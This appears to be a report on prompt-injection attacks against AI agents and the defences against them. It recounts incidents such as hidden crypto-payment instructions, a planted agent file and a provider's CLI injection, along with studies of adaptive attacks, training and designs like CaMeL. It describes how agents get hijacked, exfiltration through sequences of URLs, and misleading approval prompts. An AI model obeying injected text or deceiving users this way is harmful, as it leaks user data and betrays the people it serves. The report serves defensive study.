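In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported two websites that used hidden text to attack AI agents. One posed as a download page for a programming library. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the page asked human visitors to pay for a key, while off-screen text gave agents step-by-step instructions to pay a "license fee" in cryptocurrency. The fee was only a few dollars, perhaps to stay within the spending limits users set for their agents. The attacker also filled the page with search terms so that it would appear when developers looked for help.

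This was an attempted attack, because someone had put working payment instructions where real agents could find them. Zscaler then tested the page in a sealed environment, using an agent that could browse and pay. Four of the 26 models tested made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payments of the amount the page requested, so nothing in its records suggests that the attack worked outside the test.

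In a case from October 2026, Forever Security, another security company, said it had found an instruction file for coding agents in a customer's Downloads folder. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, which let anyone who has them use an account without logging in. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage. The company also reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

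If the account is accurate, this was an attack on a real user with tools that people use every day. However, the only source is Forever Security, a company with a product to sell. It could not determine how the file reached the folder and only assumes that a compromised website put it there. The user might instead have downloaded the file deliberately, believing it was something else, which would weaken the claim that the attack needs no action by the user.

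### When a service provider injects the prompt

The best-documented injection of late 2026 came from a large company, Alibaba Cloud. In early December, a developer reported that its official command-line tool had returned instructions to his AI agent instead of the data he had requested. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the information sought, which included the user's login name and email address, the computer's public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, operating instructions and tools. This was indirect injection through a tool's output, aimed at extracting both personal data and the system prompt.

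The developer repeated the request with separate software and confirmed that the reply came from Alibaba's own servers. Alibaba Cloud then acknowledged the practice, which it called a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop returning such text as prompts. The company blamed a high rate of requests, but that explanation is incomplete because the developer also received the text after a single request that carried the tool's identifier.

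There is no evidence that any agent sent the data. The developer supplied none, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any from others. The case therefore confirms an injection but not a theft, and the company's stated motive may well have been the real one. It is still a warning about which content to trust, because many developers would treat the output of a major provider's official tool as safe. Checking the provider's certificate would not have helped, since a certificate establishes where text came from, not whether an agent should obey it.

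### What criminals discuss and what goes unseen

Criminals are interested in agents. Bitsight, which sells threat intelligence, studied 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol rose by 67%. That figure includes mentions by people who want to use agents as well as by people who want to attack them. One seller, for example, offered an agent that runs on stolen access keys and scans other people's systems for weaknesses. The keys' owners pay for the scans, but the scheme doesn't involve injecting anything into their assistants.

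Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools specifically for indirect injection. Developing tools goes further than discussing them, but it does not show that criminals have used them in attacks. Forum discussion is a poor measure of crime. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% on the forums Bitsight studied, probably in part because of takedowns and moves to closed channels.

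Criminals can also profit from the popularity of agents without injection. Bitsight's researchers found forum members discussing a campaign that used about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories to spread malware. More than 800 of these posed as agent skills or tool servers. People who install one of these fake add-ons infect their own machines with conventional malware. As long as this works, many criminals have little reason to build a longer chain.

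Still, the lack of documented losses in these cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for most crimes. A successful injection can leave few traces. The assistant acts with the victim's own permissions, so the logs may record only that the user's account opened a file and contacted an approved site. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email as a source. A company that discovers a theft may find only the stolen password or the malware that followed, and classify the incident accordingly. It may also prefer not to disclose the incident publicly.

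Attacks that ask for cryptocurrency are among the few whose success should be visible, because anyone can inspect the payments to a known wallet. The wallet that Zscaler examined had received no payments of the requested amount. This is useful evidence about one campaign that asked for a few dollars, but it doesn't show whether other kinds of attack, such as secretly copying a mailbox, have succeeded.

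## Filters and model training as layers of defence

Most safeguards for AI assistants are probabilistic, so developers use several at once. According to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the major AI companies have converged on spreading safeguards across the model, the application and the monitoring around them. The combined protection depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attacks and on how hard the attacker tries.

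### What each safeguard does

An input classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller than the assistant's own, that reads incoming text and estimates whether it contains an injection. Developers train it on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the application blocks text that scores above a threshold. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier called PromptGuard on an agent running on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. When the injected text told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, the unprotected agent carried out the attacker's task in 25.2% of cases and the protected one in none. When the text imitated the descriptions of the agent's tools, PromptGuard reduced the rate only from 41.9% to 31.2%, probably because its training examples included many stock phrases and few imitated tool descriptions.

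Marking changes the prompt to help the model distinguish untrusted text from the user's request. One version, spotlighting, puts delimiters around retrieved text. Another, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the retrieved text to keep the model on task. Both add little overhead, but they work only if the model responds to the marking. Against injected text with forged conversation markers, spotlighting barely changed how often the agent did the attacker's task (45.7%, compared with 46.2% without it), while sandwiching cut the rate to 17.4%.

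Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source, much as OpenAI's Model Spec does. OpenAI built such a ranking into its open model GPT-OSS-20B. In tests by He and colleagues, an agent running on that model still carried out the attacker's task in 47.3% of cases, on average, across five kinds of prewritten attack. They had no version of the model without the ranking, so the result doesn't show how much the ranking helped.

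Adversarial training shows the model examples of attacks and teaches it to complete the user's task anyway. In one version, the model sees two answers, one that serves the user and one that serves the attacker, and learns to prefer the first. The attack examples can come from people, templates or another model that searches for new attacks.

An output filter looks for the result of an injection, so it doesn't need to recognise the attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter alone prevented every leak of planted secrets across 15,000 attacks. A stack of defences that relied on the model's own behaviour allowed some leaks across 5,000 attacks, but its worst severity score was 0.10, compared with 0.9 or more for each of those defences alone. The filter's perfect record calls for some caution, because a developer who plants three secrets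 knows what to protect, whereas almost any sentence in an employee's mailbox could be sensitive.

Some monitoring systems learn the assistant's normal pattern of actions and flag departures from it. Others place canary tokens, which are unique strings, in sensitive data and raise an alarm when the assistant reads or sends one. A canary token detects a theft only after the assistant has reached the data.

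Brodt and colleagues sort countermeasures by the stage of their kill chain each addresses. The table gives their ratings for the safeguards above and for the detector that catches worms by comparing input with output.

| Safeguard | Stage | Work to install | What forces an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Initial access; also persistence and remote control | Low | New attacks |
| Marking | Privilege escalation | Low | Nothing |
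| Instruction ranking | Privilege escalation | High | Nothing |
| Adversarial training | Privilege escalation | High | New attacks |
| Worm detector | Lateral movement | Low | New attacks |
| Canary tokens | Actions on objective | Low | Nothing |
| Behavioural monitoring | Actions on objective | High | New features |

The last column describes the upkeep each defence needs, not how well it works. Marking needs no updates because it contains nothing a developer could adapt to a new attack, even one that defeats it.

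The later stages of an attack have received much less attention. Brodt and colleagues count seven kinds of countermeasure against the attacker's final action, but only three each against remote control and lateral movement, and none against reconnaissance. The imbalance is larger when measured by published work, as their table cites nineteen works for countermeasures against privilege escalation and three for those against lateral movement. The gap at reconnaissance may be hard to fill because looking up which files are available is part of an assistant's normal work.

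They also conclude that every countermeasure strong enough to prevent an attack step outright makes the assistant noticeably less useful. This helps explain why developers rely so heavily on probabilistic countermeasures, which only make a step less likely to succeed.

### The case for several layers

Defence in depth means arranging several safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) traces the idea through nuclear safety, where operators combine reliable equipment with surveillance and emergency plans. People often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

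The argument depends on the holes being in different places. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, they jointly miss 1%. If they miss the same attacks, they jointly miss 10%, and the second filter adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for everything in between:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

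Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the filters' errors (counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0), and $\rho$ is the correlation between those errors on the same inputs. For the two filters in the example, this simplifies to $0.01 + 0.09\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 5.5%. The second filter still stops almost half of what the first one misses, but the pair misses more than five times as many attacks as it would if the errors were independent.

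Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often gates that check an agent's actions before they run miss the same actions. The test used 560 actions that a gate should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 between their errors.

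A judge did much better when combined with a different kind of gate, a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the rules and a judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Yang does not claim to have proved independence, since the data were too sparse. The rules also missed 52.9% of one collection of actions, mostly involving cloud services, that they had not been written to cover. Missing that many limits their use, even if their errors are independent of the judge's.

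Improving one layer may not improve the combination. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own misses by about a fifth, but a panel of three judges had already caught all the additional cases. A company that compares products by their individual accuracy could easily pay for an improvement like this.

These results come from a single-author preprint. The exact figures may not apply to injection filters, because the gates checked actions rather than incoming text. Yang also used a fixed set of actions and did not include an attacker who studied the gates.

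### Why layers miss the same attacks

Filters from different companies may have learned from similar material. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write and test software, notes that developers train on overlapping public text and sometimes adapt their models from a common base. It also cites a finding that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A difference in vendor is therefore weak evidence that two filters' errors are independent. Yang likewise found no clear advantage in pairing judges from different vendors.

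Errors can also coincide because some attacks are harder for every safeguard to stop. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, including a classifier, two detectors that read the model's internal activations, and a warning in the system prompt. They first ran the same attack twice against the model with no safeguards. Success on each harmful request had a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs. When they then attacked each safeguard separately, no pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation than that. Much of the apparent similarity between safeguards came from some requests being easier to get answered. The main tests used Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model, so the size of the effect may be different today.

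Wording that reads like an ordinary company policy can get past any filter that looks for signs of hostility, as EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier. Attackers can also search for wording that all the filters miss, so the share of attacks that all the filters miss in an ordinary test set may be a poor guide to how well they stop a determined attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a study by McKenzie and colleagues in which staged attacks defeated a whole pipeline of safeguards.

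False alarms also add up, because any one layer can block a legitimate request. Based on individual measurements of the seven safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed would have expected the full stack to refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or revises to beat a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that published defences look strong mainly because their developers tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with automated attacks that ignored how the defence worked. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences again with much more effort.

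In all their automated attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes several candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best to write the next batch. One version trains a language model to write better candidates. Another has a language model combine and alter the most successful texts. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

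The original papers for most of the twelve defences reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, prewritten attacks got an agent to do the attacker's task as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign, a form of adversarial training. The table shows the results of the adaptive attacks.

| Defence | Type | Attacker's goal | Adaptive success rate |
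|---|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Agent does the attacker's task | above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Marking | Agent does the attacker's task | above 95% |
| RPO | Optimised safety prompt | Harmful answer | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Harmful answer | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Model prints a chosen phrase | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | Agent does the attacker's task | 96% |
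| Protect AI | Classifier | Injection passes classifier and model | above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Injection passes classifier and model | above 90% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | Injection passes classifier and model | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | Injection passes classifier and model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Model does a different task | 100% |
| MELON | Second run | Agent does the attacker's task | 95% |

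The rates cannot be ranked against each other because the goals and test conditions differed. The Data Sentinel figure means the attack got past the defence in every case. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

Attackers can bypass the MELON defence more often if they know how it works. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary in the second run. If both runs call the same tool, MELON attributes the call to the retrieved text. The automated search still succeeded 76% of the time when it was given no information about this method, because it found texts that happened to work only in the first run. When it was given full details, it generated texts designed to affect the agent differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

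Successful attacks on the trained models often impersonated the system prompt. Many of the texts that succeeded against the classifiers did not look harmful or openly contradict the user. Nasr and colleagues report that combining several detectors did not solve the problem, although they give no separate success rate for combinations.

Unlike a stranger sending an email, the attackers had large amounts of computing power, and in the classifier tests they could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The study tested whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much effort that would take. It therefore shows that a near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks is no evidence of security against a capable attacker, but not that 95% of real attacks would succeed.

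### More training attacks and a weaker defence

One response is to train models on many more attacks. Developers can use an automated attacker to generate thousands of attacks, keep those that work, and train the agent to resist them. He et al. tested whether a more successful attacker produces better training material.

Researchers ran two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 new tasks. Under the most successful of the three, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did the attacker's task in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

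According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore overstate the risk on ordinary tasks.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks and receives a reward for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to copy recorded correct actions. The table shows how many of 40 tasks were hijacked, again under the most successful attack. The last column covers a third collection, from the researchers' own tool.

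| Model and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but the gap was large only in the first and just one or two tasks in the others. It is safer to conclude that a larger collection did not reliably help than that it usually does harm.

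According to He and colleagues, this happens because the attack tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns more reward by reusing it than by looking for another. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could satisfy these features by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings may therefore learn to resist only a few tricks.

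PIPETTE rewards variety of method instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirected the agent, and the system reduces these descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. Another model then scores how fully the list explains each new attack. The extra reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi \times (1 - \mathrm{ES})$$

Here $\Phi$ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and $\mathrm{ES}$ ranges from 0 for a completely new strategy to 1 for one that the list fully explains. A reworded old trick gets almost no reward. The system rebuilds the list at intervals, so a new trick also stops getting a reward once the tool has used it for a while.

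Training on PIPETTE's collection led to the fewest hijacked tasks in all four comparisons. This fits the theory that variety matters, but the collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of variety. The researchers also have not compared the scoring model's ratings of strategies with human judgment.

Supervised fine-tuning has the best security results in the table, but it also made the agents less able to complete ordinary tasks. Llama-8B completed 40.2% of these tasks before training on PIPETTE's collection and 29.9% afterwards, so some of its added security may have come from doing less.

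To avoid this, He and colleagues developed their own training method. The agent learns to check whether the latest tool output contains instructions, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. The method also gives feedback on individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection, so the model can calculate how likely each token would be under two opposite hints:

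$$r(y) = \log\frac{P(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(y \mid \text{told to obey it})}$$

A positive value means that the token $y$ fits an agent that ignores the attacker, and training makes such tokens more likely. Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks after training with this method, up from 61.9% before.

The trained agents almost never followed prewritten attacks. On average across five kinds of attack, both small models completed the attacker's task in less than 0.5% of cases. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times per task did better. On the 40 selected tasks, training reduced the hijacking rate of the more successful of two search methods from 17.5% to 2.5% with Llama-8B, from 70% to 5% with Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% with GPT-OSS-20B.

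These are large improvements, but the attacker was fairly weak. It used a language model with 4 billion parameters and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. The same search hijacked only 12.5% of the tasks on a Llama-8B agent protected by Meta-SecAlign, a defence that Nasr and colleagues had beaten 96% of the time on AgentDojo. The two tests differed in other ways too, but the gap is a reason to expect a stronger attacker to succeed more often against PIPETTE as well.

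### When blocking ruins the task

A filter can stop an attack but also keep the agent from completing the user's task. Under the attack with forged conversation markers, Qwen3-4B did the attacker's task in only 0.24% of cases with PromptGuard, slightly better than the 1.43% with PIPETTE. But it completed the user's task in only 16.2% of cases with PromptGuard, compared with 58.1% with PIPETTE and 31.9% with no defence. PromptGuard discards the whole email or document that it flags, including the facts the agent needs.

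PromptGuard reduced the agent's usefulness only under attack. With no injected text, the agent completed 63.9% of tasks with PromptGuard, slightly more than without it, so a developer who measured usefulness only on clean data would see no problem. An outsider could also make the assistant discard a shared document by adding a well-known injection phrase to it, even though the phrase would never have worked on the model.

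### When imperfect layers are enough

Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping detectors as one part of a broader defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unskilled or opportunistic attackers. Some of the hostile text that researchers have found on public web pages uses stock phrases, which classifiers catch most easily. Attackers also spend more time and money if they have to write a new attack for each product and revise it whenever the developer retrains a model.

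Blocked attempts can also reveal an attack. If a filter stops 90% of an attacker's wordings and raises an alert each time, only one attacker in ten succeeds before causing an alert. The rest give the company a chance to warn users or block the sender. This works only if someone reads the alerts and there aren't too many false alarms. It helps much less against an attacker who first tests wordings on their own account until one works, although the company that runs the assistant may spot the failed attempts there.

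Probabilistic layers such as filters and model training are a reasonable main defence where a successful attack would do little damage and the developer could undo it. One example is an assistant that summarises public web pages, holds no private data and cannot take actions. A wrong summary can do harm, but one in a thousand may be tolerable.

The same rate is much harder to accept for an assistant that can read a company's mail and send data out. An attacker can choose the target, try repeatedly and keep what they steal, so one success may be enough. Filters and training are worth having because they let fewer attacks through, but the developer also needs limits that hold after the model has obeyed the attacker.

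## System designs that remove a step from the chain

Once a model has obeyed an attacker, only ordinary software can still limit what happens next. The software should make a later step of the chain impossible, whatever the model does. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, require that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions", meaning actions that harm the system or its surroundings. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees of this kind, so they ask what useful work a more restricted agent can do.

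Suppose an employee receives an email from someone who claims to be a supplier, and she tells her assistant to send the file he requests. The sender asks for the current price list in the visible text, but in hidden text he instructs the assistant to send the salary spreadsheet instead and then delete the email. Without protection, a deceived model could do both. Three published designs would each handle this email differently.

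### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a rule for developers. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

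Property C is broader than the third part of Willison's trifecta, because it covers deleting the email as well as sending the spreadsheet.

The employee's assistant has all three properties. The developer could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, but it could not answer a new supplier, and an attacker who had taken over a trusted sender's account would still get through. Without B, the assistant would have no file to send. Without C, it could still find the file and draft the reply, but it could send the reply only to trusted recipients or after a person had checked it.

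If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval. For this task, the rule mostly determines where a person has to look. The employee would still have to notice that the attachment was the wrong file.

An agent may also switch properties partway through a session. It could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently turn off communication before opening internal files. Any attacker's text would still be in the context window, but the model would have no way to send the files out. Starting a new session with an empty context window also separates the properties, but only if nothing carries the attacker's text across. If the assistant saved a memory while reading an untrusted email, the developer has to treat that memory as untrusted input in every later session.

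Meta does not present the rule as sufficient. For example, the rule does not address false statements in an agent's answer or agents with more privileges than they need. Meta also expects some popular uses to fit the rule badly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that restrict what untrusted text can influence. The strictest is the action selector, in which the model only translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point them to the password settings. An outsider's text cannot influence the model because the model never reads it. The employee's assistant could not work this way, since it has to find out what the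 supplier wants.

The plan-then-execute pattern is less restrictive. Before the model reads anything untrusted, it lists the actions it will take, and the application refuses any others. For the employee's request, the plan might be to open the email, find the file it asks for, and send that file to the sender. Deleting the email is not in the plan, so that part of the attack fails.

The hidden text can still change which file the assistant sends, because the plan takes the file's name from the email. Protection therefore depends on how much the user has specified. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Because she specified the recipient, an injection in the calendar can change the message's text but not who receives it.

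The model also has to write the plan in a context window free of untrusted content. Otherwise, a delayed instruction can influence the plan, as in the attack on Gemini where the injected instruction took effect when the user said thank you.

Another pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans the task and decides which tools to call but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts a file name from the email, an ordinary program stores the name under a label. The privileged model refers to the label without seeing the name, and the program substitutes the real name when it calls the tool. This keeps the attacker's words away from the model that makes decisions, but the program will still fetch whatever file the quarantined model has named.

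Map-reduce applies the same idea to many documents. A separate model examines each one and returns only a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious document can still make the model wrongly count it as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the others are handled. The restriction works because a "yes" or "no" cannot contain an instruction. This format is too narrow for a model that has to summarise the supplier's email.

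In the first of the last two patterns, code-then-execute, the model writes its plan as a program. In the second, context minimisation, the application deletes the user's prompt before the model composes its answer, which helps where the user may be the attacker. For example, if a customer asks a chatbot for a car quote and adds an instruction to give a huge discount, the model no longer has that instruction when it writes the quote.

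### CaMeL: recording where each value came from

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, combines code-then-execute with checks on the data. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, a later extension, describe how it works. Applied to the employee's request, the steps are:

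1. The privileged model reads the request, but not the email, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from the email, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for it.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, showing where it came from and who may read it. These records are the "capabilities" in the name.
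5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its inputs and their records, and allows or denies the call.

The program might look like this:

```
email  = find_email(from="supplier", date=today)
wanted = quarantined_model("Which file does this ask for?", email)
file   = find_file(wanted)
send_email(to=email.sender, attachment=file)
```

The hidden text can make the quarantined model answer "salaries", so the interpreter fetches the salary spreadsheet. A sensible policy for sending a file $f$ to a recipient $r$ would be

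$$\text{allow} \iff r \in \mathrm{Readers}(f)$$

Only the personnel department may read the spreadsheet, so the interpreter won't send it to an outsider. The interpreter only compares the recipient with the list of permitted readers, so it doesn't need to recognise the email as an attack.

The records also have to follow the data when the program combines values. If a reply draws on two documents, $x$ and $y$, only people who may read both should receive it:

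$$\mathrm{Readers}(x, y) = \mathrm{Readers}(x) \cap \mathrm{Readers}(y)$$

Unless the system tracks secret data wherever it is copied, an attacker could get a secret out by having the assistant copy it into a harmless document. Tracking data in this way is called information-flow control, and computer scientists developed it decades before language models.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues claim that in CaMeL, untrusted data "can never impact the program flow". This means the attacker cannot add an action to the program. The program may still contain a condition, such as replying to an email if it asks for a price list and otherwise forwarding it to a manager, and the email's contents then determine which action the program takes. Their second claim, that CaMeL can prevent private data from leaving by unauthorised routes, depends on the policies that define what is authorised.

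In the revised CaMeL paper, the system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with "provable security", compared with 84% for an undefended agent, a reduction of about one in twelve completed tasks. The security claim is based on how the interpreter works rather than on a low attack success rate, so a more cleverly worded email does not weaken it. But it assumes that the interpreter has no errors, that the records are correct and that the policies match what the company intended.

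CaMeL does not stop an attacker from making the assistant mislead its user. If the employee asks for a summary, hidden text could make the quarantined model report that the supplier has cancelled an order. The program runs as planned and no private data leaves, so this breaks no policy. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues explicitly leave such attacks out of scope. An assistant could also write a reply that misleads a colleague or contains a new injection for the colleague's own assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues raise this risk for the two-model pattern that CaMeL builds on. A policy can restrict who receives the message, but checking its content would require another model.

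CaMeL also trusts the user's request. In Reprompt and SearchLeak, the attacker's text arrived through a hyperlink as if the user had typed it. A privileged model that received this text would write a program that follows the attacker's instructions. Separating planning from reading would not help, though the data policies might still stop a secret from leaving. The developer would have to stop links from submitting prompts, or treat prompts that arrive this way as untrusted.

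### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeL checks each tool call when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues point out two drawbacks, using the example of a security team whose agent can cut a suspicious computer off from the network, but only after the team's incident responders approve. If the agent's plan omits this approval, CaMeL detects the problem only at the last step, after the agent has done a long analysis. The second drawback is that a check on a single call cannot easily express rules about the whole task, such as a rule that every incident the agent opens must eventually be closed or passed on.

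CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of its possible paths and checks the rules on every path before any tool runs. One of its rules for payments is

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and a value is "tainted" if untrusted data has influenced it. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker produces an example of the violation, which the privileged model uses to repair the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the map finite, which can make it reject a safe plan.

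Strict policies like the payment rule are also hard to use in practice. When a user asks an assistant to pay a bill, the amount and account number usually come from the bill, which an outsider wrote, so the rule would block the payment. A developer could allow payments to accounts the user has paid before, or ask the user to confirm the details, but an attacker could try to exploit each exception.

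*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. It presents a formal language for building agents with information-flow control, and an agent written in it that implements some of CaMeL's policies. For some kinds of banking task in AgentDojo, the developer had to weaken the defences, and the language requires each exception to be stated explicitly. Comparing the agent with CaMeL also revealed holes in CaMeL's defences. Even when a design is called "provable", the proof doesn't cover mistakes in the design's rules or in the software that implements them. In response, *The LLMbda Calculus* also formally verifies the interpreter.

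In applications with several agents, if one agent passes text to another without the record of its origin, the second cannot tell that the text came from a stranger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to such systems. It also adds a multi-agent version of AgentDojo to compare three arrangements: agents without CaMeL, agents that each use it separately, and a version of CaMeL designed for the whole group.

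All of these are research systems. Commercial products have mostly relied on simpler restrictions that limit what the model can access without changing how it plans.

### Restrictions around the model

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The employee's assistant could have access only to the folder of price lists, so that no wording in the email could make it retrieve the salary spreadsheet. An ordinary login does not set this limit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The employee may be entitled to read salaries, but the assistant does not need to read them to answer a supplier for her.

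Limiting an assistant to a few tools is not enough if the tools are flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that can only search for files and move them. An injection could still make it search for confidential files and move them to a shared public drive, so the developer has to restrict the folders it can access as well as the commands it can use.

A sandbox is a sealed environment that limits what a program can touch. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend one for an agent that writes code to analyse a company's database, and they judge that it would not make the agent less useful. The sandbox keeps harmful code away from the company's other systems, but data can still leak through the agent's answers and charts, which have to leave the sandbox to be used.

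Outbound restrictions limit where data can go. In Meta's example, a travel assistant may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it composes itself. A composed address can contain private data, as in Reprompt.

The rule has to cover who supplied the address as well as who composed it. ZombieAgent, the attack that planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, got around a restriction on composed addresses by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT could spell out a secret by opening them in order. Choosing one of 36 addresses conveys

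$$\log_2 36 \approx 5.2 \text{ bits}$$

which is enough for one character. The model altered none of the addresses, yet the attacker's server could read the secret from the sequence of visits.

### Asking the user

When a task needs every dangerous capability at once, the usual safeguard is to ask the user for confirmation. This can stop the attack on the employee if she opens the attachment before approving the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this check a fairly light burden on a desktop computer, because she expects the assistant to send something, but a much heavier one through a voice interface. They also warn that even a vigilant user could miss data encoded in invisible characters.

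A person asked to approve a series of computer commands may not understand them, and an agent that queries a database repeatedly could ask for approval dozens of times. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect tired or overloaded people to approve unsafe actions, and Meta says its rule could fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning. Neither measured how often this happens.

Older research on browser warnings gives some idea of how people respond to approval requests. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt recorded responses to more than 25 million real warnings. Users continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, compared with 33.0% of Firefox's, though warning design may not explain the whole gap because the browsers had different users. People do not ignore every warning, since they continued past only about a tenth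 of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings. An assistant's approval requests differ because nearly all of them concern something the user wanted done, which gives people a good reason to get into the habit of approving.

An attacker may also be able to influence the approval request itself. In September 2025, the security company Checkmarx demonstrated an attack on Claude Code that it called "Lies-in-the-Loop". Text from an outsider led the agent to write a long, reassuring explanation that pushed the dangerous command out of view, so the user approved something quite different from what they thought it was. This weakness comes from letting the model describe its own action.

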